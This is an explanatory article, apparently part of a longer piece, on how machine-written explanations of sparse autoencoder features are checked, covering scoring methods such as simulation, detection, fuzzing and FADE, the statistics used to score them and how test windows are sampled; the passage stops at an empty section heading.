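# Validating machine-written feature explanations with targeted tests and samples

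## What a feature explanation claims and how it can be wrong

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Gemma-2-9b, a mid-sized open model from Google, uses 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. Researchers want to know what information these numbers carry, partly to audit a model for unsafe behaviour or steer it. Single positions in the list, called neurons, are hard to interpret individually because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

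A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different unit. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary. The encoder takes the activations x of one token and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations as

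x̂ = Dz + c.

Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises nonzero entries in z, so nearly all of z is zero for any one token. Each entry of z is a feature. Its value on a token is called its activation, and the feature fires when that value is above zero or a small threshold that the researcher sets. The matching column of D, called the feature's decoder direction, is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations when it fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries in which fewer than about 60 features are active at a time.

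Training gives a feature a position in the dictionary but no name, so somebody has to work out what makes it fire, and there are many features to explain. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Gemma Scope 2, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Each SAE covers one place in the network, so the total grows with the number of layers covered. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a 16,384-feature SAE for each of the 26 layers of the small Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 425,984 features in a model with 239,616 feed-forward neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and cite another with 34 million, of which only 12 million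 ever fired in practice.

### How an explainer writes an explanation

Having one model label the parts of another goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. The usual procedure still follows the same outline. Paulo and colleagues, for example, first run the model under study and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they then pick 40 stretches of text, each 32 tokens long, in which it fires. They bracket the firing tokens, list the activation strengths underneath, and pass the result to the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation (in their case Llama 3.1 70B). They prompt it for a short description of what the examples have in common. One worked example in the prompt marks the phrases "over the moon",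 "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its sample answer is that the feature fires on common idioms with a positive tone.

All forty examples are windows, short stretches of text, on which the feature fires. The explainer gets no window on which the feature stays silent, so it has no evidence of where the pattern ends. The explanation also depends on which forty windows it gets. For one feature, the explainer of Paulo and colleagues gave a clear explanation about food, eating and leftovers when shown the strongest examples, but a muddled one about prepositions, articles and possession when shown examples from the whole activation range. For other features, examples from the whole range work better. A common compromise is to mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives its explainers up to ten of the strongest examples plus five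 from each quarter of the activation range. Some features have few examples or none. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their 10 million tokens and that 30% fired no more than 200 times.

Some explainers use information other than example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the explainer the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output. Each method produces a short text that may be wrong. Researchers usually check it first with a second language model, the scorer, which uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires. They then compare these predictions with the recorded activations.

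In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, less than a tenth of a cent per feature, or about $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from a more efficient scoring method.

People are slower. Kim and colleagues built a tool to speed up human checking and timed three interpretability researchers using it. The researchers took between 0.75 and 0.93 minutes per feature to decide whether its explanations fitted. At 0.8 minutes each, checking EleutherAI's 1.5 million features would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, and cost $1.4 million at the $70 an hour the three were paid. Checking the 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary would take one person more than a century. One author later reviewed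 233 features more carefully, with a language model's notes to consult, and took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. Kim and colleagues note that studies with manual inspection typically stop at around a hundred features.

### An explanation as a classifier

Checking an explanation requires deciding what it claims. EleutherAI treats it as a classifier that separates windows where the feature should fire from those where it should not. Paulo and colleagues justify ignoring the strength of firing on the grounds that a feature is at zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that knows only when it fires, and then guesses its average strength, already captures most of the variation. A yes-or-no rule still loses some information because it treats faint and strong activations alike. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, points out that a feature may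 stand for different concepts at different strengths.

With that simplification, every window falls into one of four cells.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Window fits the explanation | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| Window does not fit the explanation | miss (c) | correct rejection (d) |

Recall is the share of firing windows that fit the explanation, a / (a + c). Precision is the share of fitting windows on which the feature fires, a / (a + b). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on firing and silent windows, ½ [a / (a + c) + d / (b + d)]. EleutherAI uses balanced accuracy because its tests contain 50 firing windows and 20 silent ones for each feature, so plain accuracy would give more weight to the firing windows.

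EleutherAI illustrates the two basic failures with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because it covers every window where the feature fires but also many where it doesn't. Changing it to "the word stop after don't" makes it too narrow, because it leaves out the cases with "won't". Leo Gao found a similar neuron, for "don't stop" and "can't stop", during the work of Bills and colleagues, and was the first to notice that the machine-written explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that an explanation covering every "stop" had scored highly under the method used at the time. They expected the problem to get worse with larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

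To illustrate the measures, suppose a corpus has a million windows. The feature fires on 100 of them, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". Another 900 windows contain "stop" in other contexts.

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.9995 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

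When the broad explanation predicts that the feature will fire, it is wrong nine times out of ten. Its balanced accuracy is still nearly perfect because its 900 false positives are a tiny fraction of the 999,900 windows where the feature doesn't fire. The narrow explanation has no false positives but scores much lower. People who choose explanations by balanced accuracy on ordinary text will therefore tend to choose broad ones.

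Precision has a trap of its own, which is that it depends on how common firing windows are in the test. Write r for recall, f for the share of silent windows that fit the explanation, and p for the share of windows on which the feature fires. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

In the corpus above, p is 0.0001 and f is about 0.0009, so the broad explanation has a precision of 0.10. In a test with equal numbers of firing and randomly chosen silent windows, p is 0.5 and the same explanation has an expected precision of about 0.999. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of firing and silent windows used to calculate it.

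The table can also be wrong because a scorer or a person misjudges whether a window "fits", even if the explanation has no fault. This happens most easily when the wording is vague.

### Kinds of error

An explanation may have nothing to do with its feature, but partial errors are more common. Later sections refer to them by these names.

- Too broad: the explanation fits many windows on which the feature is silent. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the case of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose explanation was just "belt".
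- Too narrow: the feature also fires on windows that the explanation leaves out, as when "stop after don't" omits "won't stop".
- True only of the strongest activations: the explanation fits the windows on which the feature fires hardest and fails on the weaker ones. From top examples alone, the explainer of Paulo and colleagues described one feature as the concept of a buffer; examples from the whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy".
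- One meaning given where the feature has several: *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes up a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning, and finds that it responds to quantities, to personal experiences and to indefinite articles.
- A surface cue mistaken for a concept: Meng and colleagues found a feature whose strongest token was always the word "forever", and whose published explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".
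- True of many features at once: in a set of 722 features with labels written by human experts, McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted 101 that shared the label "plural nouns".
- Right about inputs but wrong about the effect on the output: Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on competitive business and financial text, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war (as in "trade war" or "bidding war") when they amplify it.

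These kinds of error overlap. "Negative commands" would be both too broad and too narrow as an explanation of the "stop" feature, since it includes "don't go" and excludes "it won't stop". Different errors can also fall in the same cell of the table. An explanation that holds only for the strongest activations produces misses, and so does one that gives only one of a feature's three meanings. To tell these two errors apart, a checker has to look at the missed windows, which cluster at low activation in the first case and share a topic missing from the explanation in the second. Mistaking a feature for a specific word for one that represents a concept mainly produces false alarms, on windows with "eternal" or "everlasting" where the "forever" feature does not activate. A random sample of text may contain no such windows, in which case the error goes undetected.

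The last two errors on the list can occur without showing up in the table. "Plural nouns" may accurately describe each of the 101 features without telling a reader which one is meant. An accurate account of when a feature fires may also fail to predict how amplifying the feature changes the model's output. Finding the first error requires measurements on neighbouring features, and finding the second requires measurements on the model's output.

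### Features that have no short explanation

An explanation can score low because the explainer missed a better short text, or because the feature fires on such a jumble of inputs that no short text could describe them. Meng and colleagues separated these two cases by hand. They drew 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000, for one layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and read each feature's strongest examples beside its explanation on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature data. They could see no coherent pattern in the examples for 155 features. The explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22.

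The share of good explanations in that sample is 11.5% of all 200 features, or 51% of the 45 that had something to explain. The first figure matters to somebody who picks a feature at random and wants to trust its label. The second measures how well the explainer does when there is something to explain, and a better explainer could raise it considerably. Even a perfect explainer, though, would have produced sound labels for only those 45 features.

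Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the same result in a narrower dictionary for Gemma-2-9b. Three experts each judged about a hundred features by hand, and a statistical classifier, not very accurate, extended their verdicts to the rest of the 16,384. By these rough estimates, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained and 43 to 46% fired on examples with no coherent pattern. The explainer was at fault for only 5 to 9%, where it overlooked a shared spelling pattern or a shared context. The two studies differ in model, dictionary width and what the judges were shown, so the gap between 78% and 45% without a pattern is weak evidence about which dictionary is better. Both studies, however, attribute fewer failures to the explainer than to features without a pattern. A new prompt can repair a bad explanation, but it can't fix a feature without a pattern, which requires retraining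 the SAE or leaving the feature unlabeled.

The line between the two cases is not sharp. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which a second feature covered. The explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" is short and nearly right. The exception reflects an arbitrary split in the dictionary, and a feature with many such exceptions would need a long explanation.

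A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. EleutherAI describes a feature that fired on function words and punctuation, where the explainer could find nothing in common among the examples. Given the list of tokens that the feature promotes in the output, which began with "her", "she" and "herself", the explainer concluded that the feature makes feminine pronouns more likely. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature that leads the model to produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Finding no pattern in input examples therefore doesn't rule out a pattern in the outputs, and some of the 155 features that Meng and colleagues set aside may have a short explanation in terms of what they promote.

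### Two sampling problems

Researchers cannot test an explanation on all text or review every feature in a large dictionary, so they test explanations on a sample of text and review a sample of features.

Choosing inputs means choosing the windows on which to test an explanation, and this choice determines which errors the test can find. In the invented corpus above, a test with 50 randomly drawn silent windows has about a 96% chance of including none that contain "stop", in which case the explanation "the word stop" would pass without a fault. If all the firing windows come from the top of the activation range, the test cannot show that an explanation fails at lower activations. Adding more windows of the same kind does not help much with either problem.

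How reviewers choose features determines what they can conclude about the explanations nobody has read. If they take the features with the lowest scores, they will find many errors but learn little about how common errors are. A random draw gives a fair picture of the whole dictionary, but reviewers will spend most of their time on ordinary cases.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has to choose which features to test and which windows to test them on, and either choice could change without the other. For each dictionary, it tests the 100 features whose removal does the most damage to the model, plus 100 active features drawn at random. It tests each feature on up to 50 windows where the feature fires, spread over the activation range, and on 50 random windows where it is silent. A harder version uses up to 50 silent windows where a feature with a similar decoder direction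 fires.

A good sample of features does not make up for a weak sample of inputs, or the reverse. Meng and colleagues chose their 200 features at random, so the proportions they found apply to the rest of that dictionary, within the sampling error for 200 features. But the inputs were each feature's strongest examples, so some of the 23 explanations they judged accurate may be true only of the strongest activations. Examining another thousand features in the same way would not reveal this.

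## Scoring every explanation with a language model

Researchers who have explanations for a hundred thousand features usually begin by scoring all of them automatically, on test windows that the explainer did not see. A language model, called the scorer, uses each explanation to make predictions, and a formula converts how well these match the recorded activations into one number per feature. Methods differ in what the scorer predicts and in the formula, and both choices affect which errors lower the score.

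### Simulation

In simulation, the oldest method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. Bills and colleagues introduced it for neurons, with GPT-4 as the scorer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to SAEs, describes a typical procedure. The researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes an explanation from five of the twenty strongest fragments. GPT-3.5 then receives the explanation and ten new fragments, five strong and five random, and predicts a value for each of the 640 tokens.

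The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions s:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²].

The sums run over all tokens t, pooled across fragments, and ā and s̄ are the means. A perfect match gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give about 0. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that r stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the units.

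Top-and-random sampling, which mixes strong and random fragments, is a compromise. Random text alone would be the better test if there were enough of it, but 640 random tokens will contain strong activations for only the most common features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* rescored its features on random fragments only, and the scores were much lower, partly for this reason.

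Top-and-random sampling inflates the scores of broad explanations. For example, the strongest fragments for the earlier feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and random fragments seldom contain "stop". A scorer given the explanation "the word stop" will predict a high value on every "stop" and nearly always be right. EleutherAI criticises simulation for favouring recall in this way.

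Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or a third of one percent, reached 0.8, the level at which they consider an explanation to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. They also ran a more direct check, replacing the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much its output changed, but they used correlation as a substitute because it takes less compute. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this check, and that people also preferred the explanations that scored well.

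### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues instead treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer is given the explanation and five shuffled windows, and returns a list of five ones and zeros marking which windows contain what the explanation describes. It does not have to identify where in the window the feature fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each window are marked, and the scorer has to judge whether every marked token is an instance of the explanation.

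The items for both tests come from recorded activations. For detection, EleutherAI takes five firing windows from each tenth of the activation range and adds twenty random silent windows. For fuzzing, it takes seven firing windows from each tenth, marks the firing tokens in five of them, and marks wrong tokens in the other two. The number of wrong marks equals the average number of correct marks.

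Here is a small invented test for the "stop" feature, with a scorer that makes no mistakes. Bold type shows the marked token in the fuzzing items.

| Test | Window | Correct answer | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | please don't stop the music | yes | yes | yes |
| Detection | the rain won't stop today | yes | yes | no |
| Detection | wait at the next bus stop | no | yes | no |
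| Detection | prices rose again in March | no | no | no |
| Detection | she painted the kitchen blue | no | no | no |
| Fuzzing | please don't **stop** the music | yes | yes | yes |
| Fuzzing | the rain won't **stop** today | yes | yes | no |
| Fuzzing | please don't stop the **music** | no | no | no |
| Fuzzing | the **rain** won't stop today | no | no | no |

In detection, the broad explanation, "the word stop", correctly predicts both firing windows and two of the three silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½ (1 + 0.67) = 0.83. The narrow explanation correctly predicts one of the two firing windows and all three silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The broad explanation would have scored 1 without the bus stop window, and a random draw of silent windows would rarely include one like it.

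The explanation does score 1 in fuzzing, because the feature fires on every marked "stop" in the test. The wrong marks are on other words, which even a very loose explanation excludes. Some pipelines instead place the wrong marks in windows where the feature doesn't fire, but a random mark exposes the error only if it lands on a "stop". Fuzzing therefore checks whether the explanation names the right tokens but does little to check the context they need.

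The scorer can also fail at the task itself. When EleutherAI's researchers checked results by hand, they found that the scorer judged correctly marked windows well but failed almost completely on wrongly marked ones. They suspected the task was too hard for it.

Researchers turn the answers into a score in several ways. The simplest is balanced accuracy, as in the example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses the scorer's confidence. It takes the log odds of "Yes" over "No" for each window and computes the AUROC, which is the chance that a random firing window gets a higher value than a random silent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows its scorer four firing and four silent windows per feature and takes the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2uv / (u + v), where u is the accuracy on firing windows and v the accuracy on silent ones.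 An explanation vague enough to fit every window has u = 1 and v = 0, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. With so few windows, a single wrong answer lowers a perfect score to 0.86. That is too coarse for comparing two features, but tolerable when averaging over 1,000, as the paper does.

Detection and fuzzing often disagree, and the disagreements help with diagnosis. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is needed because". The scorer recognised the linking verb when "is" was marked, but without marks it missed those sentences and accepted others that merely contained such a verb. Another explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.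 A scorer can easily distinguish a marked link from marked ordinary text, but simulation also required it to identify which parts of the link activated the feature.

### Embedding scores

Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns text into vectors, instead of a scorer that answers questions. The model embeds each test window and the explanation, which is phrased as a search query. The cosine similarity between query and window is the prediction, and the score is the AUROC for separating firing windows from silent ones. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

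Embedding scoring works when firing windows share a subject with the explanation and fails when the pattern is grammatical. A feature for "plus" and similar connectives had a simulation score of 0.73, because the scorer repeatedly identified "plus" correctly. Its embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about installation costs that contains "plus" does not resemble a description of logical operators and conjunctions. An explanation about words that indicate movement or progression had the opposite result, scoring 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of its firing windows mentioned motion, but the simulation scorer marked the wrong words in them.

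### Cost and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 what each method costs when it uses 100 windows per feature.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | about $50, with an embedding model | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
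| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation reads all predictions from the scorer's probabilities in one pass. It needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the providers of the leading closed models did not offer, so anyone without a local model had to pay for the token-by-token form. The token-by-token form costs about thirty times as much as detection or fuzzing. Prices have changed since, but the cost ratios depend largely on the token counts.

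To see whether the scores track human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations fitted particular windows, on a four-point scale from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 windows, with at least five windows averaged for each explanation. Fuzzing had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Embedding reached only 0.32. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the distances between scores.)

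With 81 explanations, these figures have rough 95% intervals of 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so the order of the top three could easily change in another sample. The rating scale may also help fuzzing, since the scale's top grade is about tokens. A rater who sees a window containing "don't stop" and the explanation "the word stop" has no reason to mark the explanation down, so agreement with ratings of this kind is weak evidence that a score catches explanations that are too broad.

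Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.69 allows many errors on individual explanations. If scores and ratings roughly follow a joint normal distribution, fuzzing scores and human ratings would rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order about 75% of the time. The figure would be 71% for detection and 61% for embedding, compared with 50% by chance.

### Four measures in place of one

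A single score per feature also doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation. Puri and colleagues built FADE to separate the causes, using four measures that are each based on a different comparison.

The clarity score compares the feature's activations on texts that a language model writes from the explanation with its activations on random natural text. The score is |2q − 1|, where q is the chance that a written text activates the feature more than a random one. It is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they don't separate at all. An explanation that is too broad, such as "belt" for a feature that activates on "under someone's belt", scores low because the model writes about trousers and seat belts, which don't activate the feature. A narrow explanation such as "stop after don't" scores high because every text written from it will activate the feature.

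Responsiveness and purity use natural text, drawn from the top of the activation range and from lower levels. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the explanation, and FADE discards the texts rated 1. Responsiveness applies the same formula as clarity to the remaining texts. It is low when natural text that fits the explanation activates the feature no more than text that doesn't. Purity is the average precision of the texts ranked by activation, which measures how much of the top of the ranking fits the explanation. It is low when the feature also activates strongly on something the explanation omits. An explanation that gives only one of a feature's several meanings therefore tends to have good clarity and poor purity.

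FADE treats the feature as a classifier for the explanation, so its "precision" is the share of strongly firing texts that fit the explanation. This share is recall in the previous section's four-cell table, where the explanation predicts the feature.

Faithfulness measures how much the feature affects whether the explanation's concept appears in the model's output. Puri and colleagues amplify or reverse the feature by various factors while the model writes, and count how often the concept appears. R is the highest share of outputs containing the concept at any factor, and R₀ is the share with the feature set to zero. Faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀. A low value suggests that the explanation is wrong about the feature's effect, or that the feature has little effect on that concept.

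The measures do not match the error types one to one. The "belt" explanation had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, since belts of any kind are rare in natural text. Another overly broad explanation had low responsiveness and purity. An explanation true only of the strongest activations can get perfect scores for responsiveness and purity, because both depend only on ranks. If the texts that fit the explanation all rank at the top, neither score drops when the feature also fires weakly on many texts that don't fit. Detection can catch this error if its firing windows span the whole range of activations. The "buffer" explanation from the previous section, which left out "buff" and "Buffy", scored 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.93 for the fuller version.

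The ratings are least reliable in the middle grade. GPT-4o mini, the rater in most of the experiments, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o graded 0 and 79% of those it graded 2, but on only 45% of those it graded 1. Discarding the 1s removes much of this noise, but also removes the borderline texts, where a slightly wrong explanation is most likely to fail.

Puri and colleagues also used FADE to check simulation scores, on published explanations for 1,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was worse. The researchers attribute this to the explainer, which its developers had trained on explanations with high simulation scores. A score used as a training target is no longer an independent check. Later work tends to report several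 measures. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, implements all four FADE measures alongside detection.

### Which statistic to compute

All these methods use two lists of numbers, the feature's activation on each input and a rating of how well each input fits the explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 statistics that researchers have used, or could use, to reduce the two lists to a score.

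The first example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the explanation fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
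| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU is highest for "pet", the right answer. Recall is computed only over inputs on which the neuron fires, so broadening an explanation can never lower its recall, and "a picture" would get a perfect score. People who check whether an explanation fits a feature's strongest examples are also measuring only recall.

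Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two general tests. Both start with a correct explanation and label every input that fits it. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test labels random other inputs until twice as many are labeled, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound statistic should fall in both cases. To pass, it has to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated ones that fire on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

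The drops have exact values for a simulated neuron that matches its explanation perfectly and fires on a fraction p of inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Statistic | Drop with half the labels missing | Drop with twice the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 | fails extra labels |
| Precision | 0 | 0.5 | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | p / 2 | p | fails both |
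| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | p / (2(1 − p)) | fails extra labels |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | passes |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |

The entry for balanced accuracy matters most here because so many detection and fuzzing scores use it. If a neuron fires on a share p of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled as firing adds false alarms on a share p / (1 − p) of the silent inputs, and balanced accuracy falls by half that share. The drop is 0.056, which is easy to see, for a neuron that fires on a tenth of inputs, but only 0.00005 for one that fires on one in 10,000, as many SAE features do.

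AUROC fails the extra-labels test for the same reason, as does Pearson correlation with top-and-random sampling, the usual simulation score. On uniformly drawn inputs, Pearson correlation passes, as do F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. But cosine similarity drops sharply if a neuron's activations all rise by a constant, even though this doesn't change the neuron's function.

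Random extra labels only crudely imitate a broader concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real broader concepts from a hierarchy of word meanings. Balanced accuracy then dropped noticeably for 65% of 1,000 image-class neurons, compared with none for random labels, but this was still below the 90% mark. In another experiment, they used neurons whose correct explanations they knew and measured how well each statistic ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Pearson correlation scored 0.88 on uniform samples but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, about the same as recall alone.

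F1, like precision, depends on the mix of firing and silent windows, so replacing balanced accuracy with F1 doesn't solve the problem. Across the previous section's invented corpus of a million windows, F1 reverses the ranking. "The word stop" has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.18, while "stop after don't" has an F1 of 0.75. But on a sample of 50 firing windows and 50 random silent ones, the F1 of "the word stop" will usually be 1.

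Weighting the silent windows to represent the whole corpus doesn't make such a small test reliable. Each of the 50 would stand for about 20,000 windows. The true precision is 0.10, but the estimate would be 1 in 96% of such tests and about 0.005 in nearly all the rest. A good statistic needs enough informative silent windows, or a way to find them.

One way to find texts that fit the explanation is to have a model write them, as FADE does for clarity. This directly tests whether the feature stays silent on some of them, but it can't detect text windows where the feature fires and the explanation doesn't apply. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) combined precision on generated text with recall on existing text. It applied this measure to the GPT-4 explanations from Bills and colleagues, and even those with the highest confidence had high error rates. Oikarinen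 and colleagues attribute the difference between these error rates and the explanations' high simulation scores to top-and-random sampling.

### Sorting features by score

In a large validation, these scores are useful mainly for sorting explanations. At 2024 prices, detection and fuzzing with Llama 70B together cost about $1,700 for a dictionary of 131,000 features, and embedding costs about $65. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to first roughly separate good explanations from bad, and detection and fuzzing to check whether an explanation gets the contexts and the tokens right.

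Sorting explanations by score works best at the extremes. In a test bed of more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74, against 0.51 for random explanations, and the middle half of the features scored between 0.63 and 0.85. They used 100 firing and 100 silent windows per feature, so the choice of windows alone gives each score a margin of about 0.06 either way. With EleutherAI's 50 firing and 20 silent windows, the margin is about 0.10. A gap between 0.60 and 0.90 very probably reflects a real difference, but a gap between 0.72 and 0.78 means little. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that rankings also shift with the corpus and the random draw. Chen shows that the way test items are constructed can give away the answers.

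A low score can be due to the explainer, the scorer or the feature itself, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them. When the silent windows are chosen at random, a high score shows that the explanation covers most of what the feature fires on and isn't so vague that it fits ordinary text. The explanation "the word stop" meets both conditions, so before trusting a particular high-scoring explanation, a reviewer has to test it on windows where a broader or narrower reading would give a different answer.

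## Choosing the inputs on which to test an explanation

A researcher can record a feature's activation on every window of a large corpus in a single run of the model. Judging whether a window fits the explanation takes far more resources, because it requires a call to a scorer or some of a person's time, so researchers can judge perhaps a hundred windows out of a million.

### Strong, banded, random and mixed test sets

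The simplest test set consists of the windows on which the feature fires most strongly. To cover the whole activation range, a researcher can build a banded test set by sorting the firing windows by activation, dividing them into bands such as tenths or quarters, and drawing the same number from each. For a random test set, the researcher draws windows without regard to activation. Most current test sets combine firing windows with random windows on which the feature doesn't fire.

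The invented "stop" corpus shows how these differ. The feature fires on 60 windows with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and another 900 of the million windows contain "stop" in other contexts. Suppose also it fires more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The table gives the number of correct predictions by a scorer that makes no mistakes.

| Test set | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
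|---|---|---|
| 50 strongest windows | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 50 firing windows, five from each tenth | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 100 random windows | usually 100 of 100 | nearly always 100 of 100 |
| 50 strongest and 50 random silent windows | usually 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 50 banded and 50 random silent windows | usually 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The strongest windows reveal neither error, and even the explanation "English text" would get a perfect score on them. The banded windows show that "stop after don't" is too narrow, because two fifths of them contain "won't stop". Random silent windows rule out an explanation as vague as "English text", but they seldom include "stop", so "the word stop" passes every test in the table.

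Results from random text apply to the whole corpus without correction, but such text rarely contains the feature. A hundred random windows have a 1% chance of including one on which the "stop" feature fires, so a test that needs 50 firing windows would require about 500,000 random ones. Real features are often even rarer. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of windows.

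Mixing strongly activating inputs with random ones makes up for the scarcity of strong activations in random samples, but it favours broad explanations. In the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, the Pearson correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of units with uniform sampling, but for only 60.3% with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones.

### What the strongest activations leave out

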